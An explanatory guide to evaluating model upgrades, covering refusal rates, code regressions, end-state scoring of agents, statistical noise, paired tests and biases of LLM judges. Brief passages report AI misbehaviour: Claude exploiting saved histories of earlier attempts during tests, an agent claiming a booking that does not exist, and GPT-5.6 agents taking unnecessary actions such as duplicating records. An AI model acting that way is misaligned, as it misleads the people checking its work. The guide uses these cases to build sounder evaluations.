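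Verint's system requires the model to set a flag when it can't answer, which makes refusals easy to count. On the same kind of internal questions, Claude 3 Haiku declined 11.7%, while the newer Qwen3-235B declined 1.1%. A lower refusal rate is better only if the model isn't guessing, so the suite also needs questions that the documents don't answer. Similarly, Anthropic had to test web search in its Claude app with both questions that call for a search and questions that don't.

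### Code that works but gets worse in other ways

If an application writes code, the team can run more informative checks because it can execute the output. *ReCatcher* (Abbassi, da Silva and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that compares two models on Python programming tasks. The tool collects ten solutions per task from each model, runs unit tests for correctness, uses standard software to look for errors and clumsy code, and measures running time where both models solved the task. The paper tests two switches between OpenAI models on two public benchmarks, HumanEval+ (short algorithm puzzles) and BigCodeBench (practical tasks that use many software libraries).

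| Change of model | Benchmark | Correct solutions | Missing imports or declarations | Tasks with slower code | Tasks with faster code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o | HumanEval+ | 4.2 points better | 10.7 points worse | 0% | 65.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o | BigCodeBench | 12.2 points worse | 51.6 points worse | 20.0% | 10.4% |
| GPT-4o to GPT-4o mini | HumanEval+ | 3.5 points better | 10.6 points better | 80.5% | 0.6% |
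| GPT-4o to GPT-4o mini | BigCodeBench | 11.4 points better | 28.3 points better | 15.4% | 21.1% |

GPT-4o was generally considered the stronger model, yet it more often left out import statements its code needed. Missing imports stop a program from running, so they probably explain much of GPT-4o's drop in correctness on BigCodeBench. A test harness that added the usual imports automatically might have hidden the problem.

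The 80% for GPT-4o mini in *ReCatcher* is the share of tasks on which the new model's code ran measurably slower, although the paper's summary describes it as a loss of speed. It doesn't show how much slower the code ran, and on short puzzles the difference may be too small to matter. The paper's measurements still support testing several qualities separately, but the researchers queried the models in January 2025, so the results are no guide to the strengths of current ones.

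Abbassi and colleagues also compared unit tests with a language model judge on the same code. For one pair of models, the newer version scored 1.95 points better on the tests but 3.01 points worse with the judge, which recognised only 40% of the incorrect solutions. A team that can run the output should do so before using a judge.

### Scoring agents by the end state

An agent is a model that takes several steps and uses tools, for example to look up an order and issue a refund. Its final message is poor evidence of what it did. Anthropic gives the example of a booking agent that tells the user "Your flight has been booked" even though the database may contain no reservation, so the reliable test is to check the database.

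For the support company, a refund item would start from a saved copy of a test database in which a customer has one refundable order. The team restores that copy before each run, lets the agent handle the request, and then uses code to check that the refund exists, the amount is right and every other order is unchanged. Skipping the restore can make agents look better or worse than they are. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the saved history of earlier attempts.

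Two agents can reach the same correct result by different routes, so Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* and Anthropic both advise against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls. Anthropic also suggests partial credit, since an agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails immediately.

RealClawBench shows that teams can build such checks from real work. Lv and colleagues judged that code could score 5,260 of 6,995 good-quality sessions. They developed 414 of these into candidate tasks and kept 281 after review. Each task has an instruction, a reconstructed starting folder and a program that inspects the result. The time limit also affects the score. Across 14 models, the average pass rate was 53.3% with five minutes per task, 55.8% with ten and 56.2% with fifteen. A team should fix the limit in advance,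 near the longest wait its users would tolerate.

End-state scoring can't measure everything. Lv and colleagues removed tasks that needed subjective judgement, and acknowledge that their checks may miss poor design, weak security and useful partial work. An agent could also open another customer's record while correctly issuing a refund, so a privacy rule needs its own check on the log of tool calls. The expected result may also be too narrow. Claude Opus 4.5 was marked as failing one flight-booking test because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. The company has to decide whether it wants agents to do that, and the test item should state its decision.

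### How a suite loses its value

Once every model passes an item, it still protects against regressions but can't help a team choose between models. Qodo, which makes code-review software, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's tests consisted of single-step coding problems, and the model had improved on longer tasks. Qodo had to build a new test to see the gain. The support company can move items that several generations of models have passed into its regression suite and replace them with harder questions.

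Adapting prompts also makes a suite's scores less reliable. A team tries a new wording, keeps it if the score rises, and repeats, but some of those rises are due to chance. If ten prompts are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest-scoring prompt will look, on average, about 3 points better than it is, which is as large as the support company's non-inferiority margin.

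The team should set aside part of the suite before any tuning starts and run it only for the final decision. Near-copies of a question should all go in the same part, because tuning on a copy in the working set will also raise the score on a copy in the held-out set. Each time the team changes the prompt in response to held-out failures, those items become part of the working set, and the team needs new held-out items.

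Customers' questions also change, for example when the company launches a product or rewrites its returns policy. If only the mix of questions changes, the team can update the traffic shares and recompute the weighted score from stored answers. New kinds of question require new test items. Lv and colleagues repeated their procedure on later sessions and obtained 34 new tasks. The mix of work had changed only slightly, but their users were employees of one organisation, and what a shop's customers ask may change faster.

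Replacing test items on a schedule keeps a suite from becoming outdated unnoticed. Every quarter, the support company could replace some items with recent questions, label the new version of the suite, and run the incumbent model on the new items while the provider still serves it. This takes regular work, and Anthropic found that a dedicated team should own the test software while product teams and subject experts write most of the items. Once the suite is set up, a full run can be quick. *Evals for subjective, stateful agents* (Zhu and Arasanipalai, 2026) reports that Descript, which makes video-editing software, replays real users' projects for each change of model and gets figures for quality, cost, speed, errors and tokens in under six hours.

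Replacing items breaks the comparison with earlier scores, because the new questions may be harder. A small core of items that never changes preserves a basis for comparison. If the candidate scores 4 points lower on the new version of the suite than the incumbent did on the old one, but the two score the same on the core, the new questions probably explain the difference. The company can also use the core to compare a new model with one the provider has already retired, from the old model's stored answers. The core should not decide which model the company chooses, because after a few years the team will have tuned its prompts against those items many times.

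## Telling a real difference from noise

Suppose the support company runs both models once on a suite of 400 items. The incumbent passes 340 (85%) and the candidate passes 348 (87%). Some of that 2-point lead may be luck, and the candidate may also fail some items that the incumbent passed.

### Where the noise comes from

Luck affects the scores in two ways. The 400 items are only a sample of what customers ask, and a different 400 might have suited the incumbent better. Each model also gave only one of the many answers it could have given to each item. If the incumbent answers a question about a lost parcel correctly seven times in ten, a single run still records only a pass or a failure. Wang (2025) calls these effects data noise and prediction noise in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*.

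Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, combines them in a formula for the variance of an average score, which is the square of its standard error:

variance = (variation between items + variation between answers ÷ runs per item) ÷ number of items

Extra runs reduce only the noise that comes from varying answers. A hundred runs would show very precisely how a model does on these 400 items, but not how it does on the questions the company left out. Extra items also reduce the noise that comes from the choice of questions, so 2,000 answers to different questions always give a more precise average than five answers to each of 400. Repeats are still worth considering because preparing a new item costs much more than generating a new answer.

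Two studies seem to disagree about how much repeats help. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times each on 99 programming problems. On average, a model got the same result in all five runs on about 80% of the problems, so even unlimited repeats would have narrowed a typical model's confidence interval by only 14%, and by 23% at most. Wang found that repeats can help a great deal. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, a team that runs each model once and ignores which items each one passed needs a gap of about 11 points between two models for the difference to be significant. Matching the results item by item and averaging many runs lowers this to 2 to 4 points.

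Wang's findings differ from those of Zhou and colleagues because the two studies measured different things. Most of the noise in a single model's score comes from some problems being harder than others. When two models answer the same problems, subtracting one result from the other cancels the difficulty they share, and much of the remaining noise comes from variation in the answers. A team choosing between models is making the same kind of comparison as Wang. Temperature also matters. On one benchmark, Wang found that answer variation dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and variation among problems dominated at 0.2. Zhou and colleagues used 0.3 for most models.

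Lowering the temperature to get steadier scores is a bad idea even where the provider still allows it. A question that the model gets right 60% of the time may become one it always gets right, and a 40% question one it always gets wrong. Miller points out that this can bias the average and can also shift the noise from the answers to the choice of questions, where repeated runs can't reduce it. Lowering the temperature doesn't make runs identical either. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents in twelve combinations of model, harness and temperature, ten times each, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the spread was no smaller at temperature zero.

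### Comparing a model with itself

An A/A test runs the same model twice with the same prompt and settings, then compares the results as though they came from two models. Any difference is noise. Arnob (2026), in *LLM regression testing*, ran Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model, ten times on 150 mathematics problems. Its accuracy ranged from 81.3% to 86.0%. In 10 of the 45 possible pairs of runs, the scores differed by 3 points or more, so a team that treated a 3-point drop as a regression would often have raised a false alarm. A paired test on the individual problems produced no false alarms.

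The spread can be much larger when a judge does the scoring. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 identical runs of a 95-task benchmark for tool-using agents, with scores from 57.9% to 76.8% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If each task passed or failed independently, the standard deviation would be at most about 4.7 points. With only 23 runs, the excess may be chance, but it suggests that something moved many tasks up or down together. One possible cause is the scoring software, which writes new grading criteria for every run.

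An A/A test can also expose a faulty statistical method. In *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, Ren and Ahn (2026) took the logs of a business-analysis agent with 1,136 users and randomly split the users into two halves 4,000 times, so the halves differed only in who was in them. A test that treated each of the 8,537 conversation turns as independent raised at least one false alarm in 98% of the splits. Turns from one user tend to resemble each other, and a few heavy users can shift a half's results. Treating each user as a single unit, with thresholds tuned on half of the splits, reduced false alarms to 4.5% across seven measures.

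Test suites have the same problem when several items come from one customer or reword one question. Miller found that allowing for such groups made the standard error three times as large on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. Treating each group as one unit when calculating the interval corrects for this.

An A/A test that finds no difference shows only that the method doesn't raise false alarms, and a method that never raised any alarm would also pass. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, compares testing a method to checking a laboratory scale, which should give the same reading when it weighs the same object twice and should also read a known 100-gram weight as 100 grams. Kaplan trained two small models on increasing shares of harmful advice to learn how large a change the test could detect. Ren and Ahn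 planted faults in their logs. Their method detected a 3.2-point rise in failed turns 80% of the time, but the rate of users repeating a request had to rise by 18.1 points to be detected as reliably. The support company could run a simple version of this check by deleting a paragraph on refunds from the incumbent's prompt and confirming that the suite detects the decline.

### The paired comparison

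The company ran both models on the same items, so it can sort the 400 results into four groups. The calculation assumes that the scoring has no errors, which is reasonable when code checks the answers but not when a judge does.

| | Candidate passes | Candidate fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent passes | 316 | 24 | 340 |
| Incumbent fails | 32 | 28 | 60 |
| Total | 348 | 52 | 400 |

Only the 56 items on which the models disagree (14% of the suite) favour one model over the other. The candidate lost 24 items and gained 32, for a net gain of 8 items or 2 points. The standard error of that difference is:

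√((0.14 − 0.02²) ÷ 400) = 0.0187, or 1.87 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 2 points, from about −1.7 to +5.7. McNemar's test addresses the narrower question of whether the two models could be equally good. If they were, each of the 56 disagreements would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The test compares the 24 losses with the 32 gains:

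(32 − 24)² ÷ (32 + 24) = 1.14, which gives p ≈ 0.29

Equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about 29% of the time, so the company can't claim the candidate is better. It can still switch to save money, because the whole interval lies above −3 points, the largest loss it decided to accept.

Ignoring the pairing would waste information. If the company used only the two totals, as it would have to if the models had answered different questions, the standard error would be 2.45 points and the interval would run from −2.8 to +6.8. The candidate would still narrowly meet the margin.

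The candidate's small lead also helped it pass. If both models had passed 340 items, with the same number of disagreements, the interval would have run from −3.7 to +3.7 points and the company could not have ruled out a 3-point loss. A candidate exactly as good as the incumbent meets the margin only about 36% of the time with 400 items, and 80% of the time with about 1,200. A team that plans to switch for cost reasons should calculate how many items it needs before testing, because an adequate model will usually fail a suite that is too small.

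### How many items and how many runs

The smallest difference that a test will detect 80% of the time follows from the share of items on which the models disagree. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives the formula for a paired test at the usual 5% threshold:

smallest detectable difference = 2.80 × √(share of disagreements ÷ number of items)

For the support suite this is 2.80 × √(0.14 ÷ 400), or 5.2 points. Detecting a 1-point difference would take about 11,000 items, or about 19,000 without pairing, because halving the difference quadruples the items needed. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found a similar advantage for pairing. Across 40 comparisons of public benchmark results, the unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many items. Kotawala also warns that some common sample-size calculators are easy to misuse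 for paired data. In one example, three of five led to 515 items when the right number was 1,028.

An exact paired test needs at least six disagreements, all in the same direction, to reach p < 0.05 (*Consistency Is Not Correction*, 2026). If the suite has only five items on disputed charges, the candidate could fail all five after the incumbent passed them, and the difference wouldn't be significant. The company should still take that result seriously.

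To choose between adding items and adding runs, the team needs to measure how much of the disagreement comes from answers that change between runs, which it can do with A/A tests of both models. Suppose each model gives a different result on 7% of items when the team runs it again. Half of each model's rate counts towards the answer noise in the comparison, so together the models account for 7 of the 14 points of disagreement. The table shows the smallest difference the team could then detect 80% of the time.

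| Items | 1 run per model | 5 runs per model | 10 runs per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 5.2 points | 4.1 points | 3.9 points |
| 1,200 | 3.0 points | 2.3 points | 2.2 points |
| 11,000 | 1.0 points | 0.8 points | 0.7 points |

Most of the benefit of repeated runs comes from the first few. Zhou and colleagues derive the best number of runs per item from the cost of a new item relative to the cost of another run. If items and runs contribute equally to the noise, the best number is the square root of that ratio. For example, if preparing a new item costs 25 times as much as running and scoring both models once more, about five runs per item is best.

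Some published figures look more favourable because they treat the items as fixed. Arnob estimates that 150 items can detect a difference of 8.15 points with one run and 3.6 points with five. Five runs would help that much if variation between runs were the only noise, which is true when a model is compared with itself but not usually when two models have different strengths. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an estimate by Bjarnason and colleagues that about 9 runs of a 500-task benchmark can detect a 2-point gain, and about 36 a 1-point gain. Estimates like these are useful for judging how small a difference a team can detect between two models on those tasks, but less so for new tasks.

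It is also a common error to treat repeated runs of the same items as independent observations, such as by counting five runs of 400 items as 2,000 observations. Zhou and colleagues found that pooling runs this way made the interval for new problems about half as wide as it should be. The team should average each model's runs on each item, subtract one model's average from the other's, and calculate the standard error from the 400 differences.

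### What three GPT releases did to individual items

An average can rise by 2 points because the candidate is slightly better everywhere, or because large gains outweigh large losses. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) measured which happened when a customer moved between GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In July and August 2026 they gave each model 900 public benchmark items 50 times, collecting 135,000 answers in all. The items were 500 graduate-level knowledge questions from SuperGPQA, 100 olympiad problems from the hard part of Omni-MATH, and 300 prompts from IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions about its output. They changed only the model name between runs and kept the reasoning effort at medium.

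Fifty runs give a usable pass rate for every item. Xu and Wu called an item reliably improved or reliably regressed if its pass rate moved by at least 20 points and the change was statistically significant under Fisher's exact test, which compares two sets of passes and failures. Because they tested hundreds of items, they tightened the significance threshold with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which aims to keep false alarms to about 5% of the flagged items. They called an item practically equivalent if the 95% interval for its change lay entirely within 20 points of zero, and inconclusive otherwise.

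To check the rule, they pooled the 100 answers from two models for each item, split them at random into two groups of 50, and applied the whole procedure again. They did this 1,000 times. The rule flagged no items in at least 95% of the shuffles, so chance is very unlikely to explain the changes below.

| Move | Benchmark | Change in average | Items reliably improved | Items reliably regressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
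| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Omni-MATH | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | IFBench | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Omni-MATH | −4.1 points | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | IFBench | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 points | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| | Omni-MATH | +3.2 points | 10.0% | 5.0% |
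| | IFBench | −2.0 points | 10.7% | 13.3% |

Every row has both improvements and regressions. In the six rows where the average rose, between 4.4% and 8.3% of items got reliably worse. The 8.3% comes from IFBench, where the average rose by only 1.9 points. In the paper's summary, it appears beside a 7.3-point gain, but that gain is from Omni-MATH.

On Omni-MATH, skipping a version changed fewer items than either single upgrade did. Between GPT-5.4 and the next release, 23% of items changed reliably, and 24% did between that release and GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 15% differed between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Some items that changed in the first upgrade evidently changed back in the second.

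Xu and Wu chose these benchmarks because the models' answers to them varied. In a preliminary screening, they kept only benchmarks where, on at least 35% of sampled items, some model scored between 10% and 90%. MMLU-Pro, a widely used knowledge test, had 2 such items out of 30. An application whose questions are mostly easy would probably show fewer changes. Xu and Wu also tested the models one after another over two weeks, so any change in OpenAI's service during that time would look like a difference between versions.

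### Strict and loose scoring

IFBench can score each answer in two ways. Strict scoring applies a rule to the answer exactly as the model wrote it. Loose scoring makes a fixed set of small formatting changes to the answer before applying the rule.

| | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict pass rate | 62.8% | 64.6% | 60.7% |
| Added by loose scoring | 6.3 points | 5.1 points | 9.0 points |
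| Loose pass rate | 69.1% | 69.7% | 69.7% |

Moving from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol lowered the score by 3.9 points under strict scoring but by only 0.04 points under loose scoring. Xu and Wu's failure counts show the same pattern. Answers that failed only because of their format rose from 771 to 1,352 out of 15,000, while the number of other wrong answers barely changed, from 4,528 to 4,534.

Which score matters depends on how the application uses the answer. If the support company's code reads a refund amount from a field and rejects anything in the wrong format, the strict score reflects what customers will experience. If the answer goes straight to a customer as text, a stray heading does little harm, and the loose score is closer to what the customer will experience. A team should report both scores because a large gap between them suggests a formatting problem, which is probably easier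 to fix than a loss of understanding.

### What a single run misses

*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) had earlier found a similar mixture of gains and losses in much smaller open models. The study compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3, running each model ten times on 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions at a temperature of 0.7. For each question, it divided the change in pass rate by the change that random variation would typically produce, a method clinical psychologists use to decide whether a patient has really improved. It counted a change as reliable if the ratio was above 1.96 or below −1.96.

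Llama's average rose by 1.6 points, with 11.0% of questions improving reliably and 10.3% getting worse. Qwen's average rose by 2.8 points, with 15.3% improving reliably and 12.7% getting worse. Scores fell in physics for Llama 3.1 and in law for Qwen 3.

Cacioli then compared these classifications with a conventional single run of each Llama model at temperature zero. The single runs showed no change on 179 (42%) of the 425 reliably changed questions. They also flagged 329 questions as changed, 83 of which (25%) had not changed reliably. Those 83 were only about 5% of all the unchanged questions. In the paper's summary, the 25% is mistakenly described as the share of unchanged items that were falsely flagged.

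The study gives inconsistent totals for changed Llama questions, 426 in one part of the analysis and 591 in another. In its permutation check, the number of Qwen regressions was within the range expected by chance. That is odd, because the typical reliably changed Qwen question moved by nine answers out of ten, which random variation almost never causes. The check shuffled the answers in whole blocks, which may have preserved such large shifts. Xu and Wu's check is more convincing because it shuffled individual answers.

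Xu and Wu's data show a similar pattern for single runs on much stronger models. They picked one of the 50 answers at random for each item and model, then looked at the items that went from a pass to a failure.

| What 50 runs showed | Single runs: pass became failure | Single runs: failure became pass | Single runs: no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliably regressed (202) | 87 | 10 | 105 |
| Reliably improved (255) | 8 | 120 | 127 |
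| Practically equivalent (1,868) | 26 | 25 | 1,817 |
| Inconclusive (375) | 54 | 66 | 255 |

Only half of the 175 apparent losses were reliable regressions, and they made up 43% of all the reliable regressions. If the support company's items behaved the same way, about 12 of its 24 lost items would be real regressions, and there would be more among the items that did not flip. The true proportions will depend on how variable its own questions are.

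### Finding the regressions that matter

A team can run every item a few times, then repeat only those whose results are in doubt. Running every item 50 times would be wasteful, since many give the same result each time. *AgentLens* (2026) tested coding agents on 32 scenarios in five identical runs, and 15 scenarios passed every time, one always failed and 16 varied.

In the support example, one run of each model takes 800 answers. The company can then run both models ten more times on just the 56 items that flipped, which takes another 1,120 answers instead of the 8,000 needed to repeat the whole suite ten times. It should judge each item on the new runs alone, because it selected these items for their unusual first result. It should not use the reruns to revise the overall pass rate, because giving the candidate another try only on the items it failed would raise its score even if it had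 not improved.

This approach confirms losses but doesn't find the ones the first pass missed. If the incumbent always passes an item and the candidate passes it 60% of the time, the candidate has a 40% chance of failing it in one run but a 78% chance of failing it at least once in three. The company could run the candidate three times on items where a mistake would be expensive, such as refunds, and once on the rest. It can also run the incumbent five times on the whole suite and store the results for comparison with every later candidate. A failure on an item that the incumbent passed all five times deserves more attention than one on an item it passes half the time.

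The next step is to read the lost items and sort them by type. Suppose that 11 of the 24 losses concern refunds, but only 6 of the 32 gains do. The candidate then gets five more refund questions wrong and 13 fewer questions of other types wrong. If a wrong refund answer costs the company $8 and any other wrong answer costs $2, the extra refund errors cost $40 and the improvements save $26. If the suite mirrors real traffic, the candidate's mistakes would cost $14 more per 400 questions, or 3.5 cents an answer, despite its higher pass rate. That is more than half of the 6 cents it saves.

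A split of 11 to 6 is far from significant, so the company shouldn't conclude that the candidate is worse at refunds in general. But it has good reason to read those 11 answers and write more refund items. If several of the answers contain the same mistake, such as quoting the old returns period, that is much stronger evidence than the count.

Scores for categories with few questions can mislead even after many repeated runs. In Xu and Wu's results, the pass rate from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 rose by 24 points on the six law questions and fell by 27.5 points on the four military science questions. The 50 runs measured performance on those ten questions quite precisely, but ten questions are far too few to represent two academic fields.

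### Testing many items, many candidates and many times

Testing items one by one multiplies false alarms, just as comparing models on many measures does. If a team tests 400 unchanged items separately at the 5% level, it can expect up to 20 apparent changes. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure deals with this by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest and comparing each with a threshold that rises with its rank:

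threshold = 0.05 × rank ÷ number of tests

The team finds the last p-value in the list that is below its threshold, and flags that item and all those before it. With few repeats, this correction makes it hard to show that any one item has changed. For example, if the incumbent passes ten runs out of ten and the candidate passes five, p = 0.03, which looks significant if only that item is tested. If the team tests 24 lost items and only one has really changed, the candidate could pass at most two of its ten runs on that item for it to be flagged. Ten runs per item are enough to decide which failures to read first, but usually not enough to show statistically that each one reflects a real change.

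Setting a minimum size of change also helps, because with enough data even trivial differences become significant. Kotawala describes two models whose scores differ by 0.46 points on 10,042 items, where one standard version of McNemar's test gives p = 0.049 and another gives 0.054. For most applications, it wouldn't matter which is right. *AgentAssay* (2026) calls a change in an agent's pass rate a regression only if it is both significant and larger than a size chosen in advance, much like Xu and Wu's rule for items.

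Comparing several candidates with the incumbent also raises the chance that one will look better by luck. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% error rate by the number of candidates. With five candidates, each needs a 99% interval instead of a 95% one, and detecting a given difference takes about 1.5 times as many items. The support company's candidate would still meet the 3-point margin, since its 99% interval runs from about −2.8 to +6.8. The best of five candidates, like the best of several prompts, will still tend to look better than it is, so the company should check that candidate's lead on held-out items.

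Checking the results after every batch and stopping as soon as they look good also raises the false alarm rate. Some methods allow continuous checking, but in Kotawala's example they roughly doubled the number of items needed. A team with a fixed suite can avoid the problem by setting the number of items and runs beforehand and checking the results once, at the end.

### What public benchmark items can say about an application

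Public test items are useful for learning how model upgrades behave in general, because there are many of them, their answers are known, and researchers can run them 50 times.

Published studies of model upgrades are a poor guide to which of an application's questions will suffer. Cacioli gave the same test to a pair of Llama models and a pair of Qwen models, and found almost no relationship between the questions affected by each upgrade. If one upgrade's regressions don't predict another's on identical questions, they are unlikely to predict what happens to a company's refund requests. The share of affected items in Xu and Wu's study doesn't carry over either, because they deliberately selected benchmarks where models were inconsistent.

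A new release can even score higher on average on public tests but lower on private ones. According to Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting*, two GPT-5.6 models beat GPT-5.5 on most public tests of agents. But on 711 private workflows modelled on business tasks, every GPT-5.6 configuration scored lower than the matching GPT-5.5 one. Where GPT-5.5 reliably succeeded and GPT-5.6 reliably failed, two-thirds of the failures came from unnecessary actions, such as creating duplicate records, or from writing a wrong value. Toloka sells data and evaluation services, so it benefits when companies distrust public scores. Its workflows, like the public tests, are also not the support company's own.

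Public results can still suggest what to test. For example, Toloka's duplicate records are a reason to add items that check whether an agent issues each refund only once.

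## Using a language model as the judge, and its biases

Code can check a refund amount or find a missing field, but it can't tell whether an answer addresses the customer's question, so the judge scores that part. The judge's prompt contains the customer's question, one or more answers, and instructions for scoring them. A judge costs much less than human readers. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, paid $77.81 for two models to score 2,000 answers, and estimated that having three people score each answer would have cost $5,000 to $7,500.

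Some of a judge's mistakes are random and largely cancel out over 400 items. Others depend on something besides quality, such as an answer's length or which model wrote it. Testing more items doesn't remove this bias. It only narrows the confidence interval around a wrong result.

Bias does less harm when a team compares two prompts for the same model, because the answers usually have a similar style and most of the judge's error cancels out. The error may not cancel out when the team compares two releases, because the candidate may write longer answers than the incumbent or belong to the judge's *family*, the related models that one developer releases. Either could raise the candidate's score without any improvement that customers would notice.

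### Three ways to set up a judge

The simplest design gives the judge one answer and a rubric, a written list of what a good answer must do. The judge then passes or fails each answer, which suits the support company's decision. The company can count the items that only one model passes, compare the difference with its 3-point margin, and reuse the incumbent's verdicts for the next candidate, provided the judge hasn't changed.

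Grades on a scale are harder to use than a pass or a fail. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models graded each other's medical answers out of 25. The judges put the weakest model's answers near the bottom of most rankings but still gave them an average of 16.4, against 23.1 for the strongest model's. Judges also differ in how generously they grade, so a 4 from one isn't equivalent to a 4 from another.

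A judge can also score an answer against a reference, which may be an approved answer or the source text. The support company stored the policy pages and order records with each item, so it already has the source text. The source is usually the better reference, since an answer can be right without resembling the approved one. Scoring against a reference suits factual claims, but it doesn't show whether an answer is clear or polite. If the policy page is out of date, the judge will pass an answer that repeats the outdated information.

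In a pairwise design, the judge compares two answers to the same question and picks the better one. This can reveal differences between answers that would both pass a rubric, such as clearer instructions. But it produces a share of wins, which the company can't compare with a margin set in terms of pass rate. A candidate could win 60% of the pairs because its answers read better, yet pass the same items as the incumbent. Every new pair of models also needs new verdicts. Pairwise judging is most useful once two models have both met the margin and the team wants to know which one writes better answers.

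### A rubric for the support assistant

If you ask the judge only whether an answer is good, a friendly tone can make up for a wrong deadline. Asking separate yes-or-no questions about the tone and the deadline prevents that.

| Question for the judge | What the judge compares the answer with |
|---|---|
| Does the answer deal with the question the customer asked? | The customer's message |
| Does a policy page support every statement about company policy? | The stored policy pages |
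| Do all dates, amounts and order details match the record? | The stored order record |
| Does the answer include every required fact? | A short list stored with the item |
| If the pages don't settle the question, does the answer admit that and offer a human agent? | The stored policy pages |

An answer passes only if it gets a yes to every question that applies. Suppose a customer wants to return opened headphones that she bought 20 days ago, and the policy page allows 14 days for opened products. An answer that promises a refund within 30 days fails the second question, even if it is apologetic.

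The judge can probably answer all the questions in one call. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested twelve judges on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. For each pair, a person had recorded which answer was better on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. When the judges gave only verdicts, asking about each criterion in a separate call made almost no difference to their agreement with people. When they had to write their reasons first, separate calls lowered agreement for all twelve, by an average of 3 points on a 100-point scale. Those criteria are broader than the support company's questions, so it should check this on its own items.

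A judge's written reasons can help a person find what it misread, but they don't show that its verdict is right. Mikhailov and colleagues had people read some of the judges' explanations and infer which verdict each one supported. When the judge was wrong, readers inferred its wrong verdict from 87% of the explanations and the correct one from 2%.

### A pairwise run, step by step

Suppose the company wants to know which model's answers are better overall. For each of the 400 items, it takes one stored answer from each model, removes anything that identifies the model, and labels the answers A and B. The judge receives the question, the policy pages and both answers, and returns A, B or a tie. The company then sends the same answers in the opposite order as a separate request, so that the first verdict can't influence the second. This produces 800 verdicts.

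The company can combine the verdicts as Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) do in *Who Judges Matters*. They count a win for the candidate as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, then average the two verdicts on each item to get its score.

| Verdicts in the two orders | Items | Candidate's score per item |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate wins both | 120 | 1 |
| Candidate wins one, the other is a tie | 30 | 0.75 |
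| Both are ties | 80 | 0.5 |
| Contradictory: each model wins once | 60 | 0.5 |
| Incumbent wins one, the other is a tie | 20 | 0.25 |
| Incumbent wins both | 90 | 0 |

The candidate scores 217.5 out of 400, or 54.4%, where 50% would mean no difference. The standard error, calculated from the 400 item scores rather than the 800 verdicts, is about 1.9 points. The 95% interval runs from 50.7% to 58.0%, so the lead is barely distinguishable from zero.

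The contradictory items show why each pair needs to be judged in both orders. Suppose the judge picked whichever answer came first on 48 of those 60 items, and whichever came second on the other 12. If the company had always shown the candidate first, the 48 would have counted as wins and the 12 as losses. Leaving aside the 50 items with one tie, the candidate's record would have been 168 wins to 102 losses instead of 120 to 90.

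Ties and contradictions get the same score but mean different things, so the company should count them separately. Two ties suggest that the answers are equally good, while a contradiction shows only that the judge's verdict depended on the order or on chance. Dropping both groups would exaggerate the candidate's lead, since it won 57% of the 210 items on which one model won twice.

Judges also call too few ties. In Mikhailov and colleagues' data, people saw no difference in truthfulness in 72% of pairs and none in safety in 95%, and judges chose a tie far less often. In 8.9% of comparisons, the five best judges all gave the same verdict and the person disagreed. In 57% of those cases, the judges picked a winner where the person saw a tie. Successive releases will often answer a routine question equally well. A judge that picks a winner anyway has to base the choice on something other than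 quality, which lets its biases affect the result.

### Position

Some judges favour the first answer, or less often the second, regardless of content. Mikhailov and colleagues measured this by scoring each judgement +1 if the judge picked the first answer, −1 if it picked the second and 0 for a tie, then averaging the scores over both orders. A judge with no position preference averages 0.

| Judge | Position score | Verdicts that survived the swap |
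|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.48 | 31% |
| GPT-4o mini | +0.16 | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.01 | 68% |
| GPT-5 | −0.07 | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.01 | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.00 | 87% |

The stronger judges had almost no average preference for a position, but they could still be inconsistent. Qwen3-32B changed its verdict on nearly a third of the pairs when the order changed.

Awuni and colleagues found much worse results for four older families of open models, where the winner changed with the order in 55.4% of pairs. A rate that high can't come from indecision alone. Suppose a judge slightly prefers one answer on its content and picks it with probability *p* each time. It contradicts itself when it picks that answer only once:

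reversal rate = 2 × p × (1 − p)

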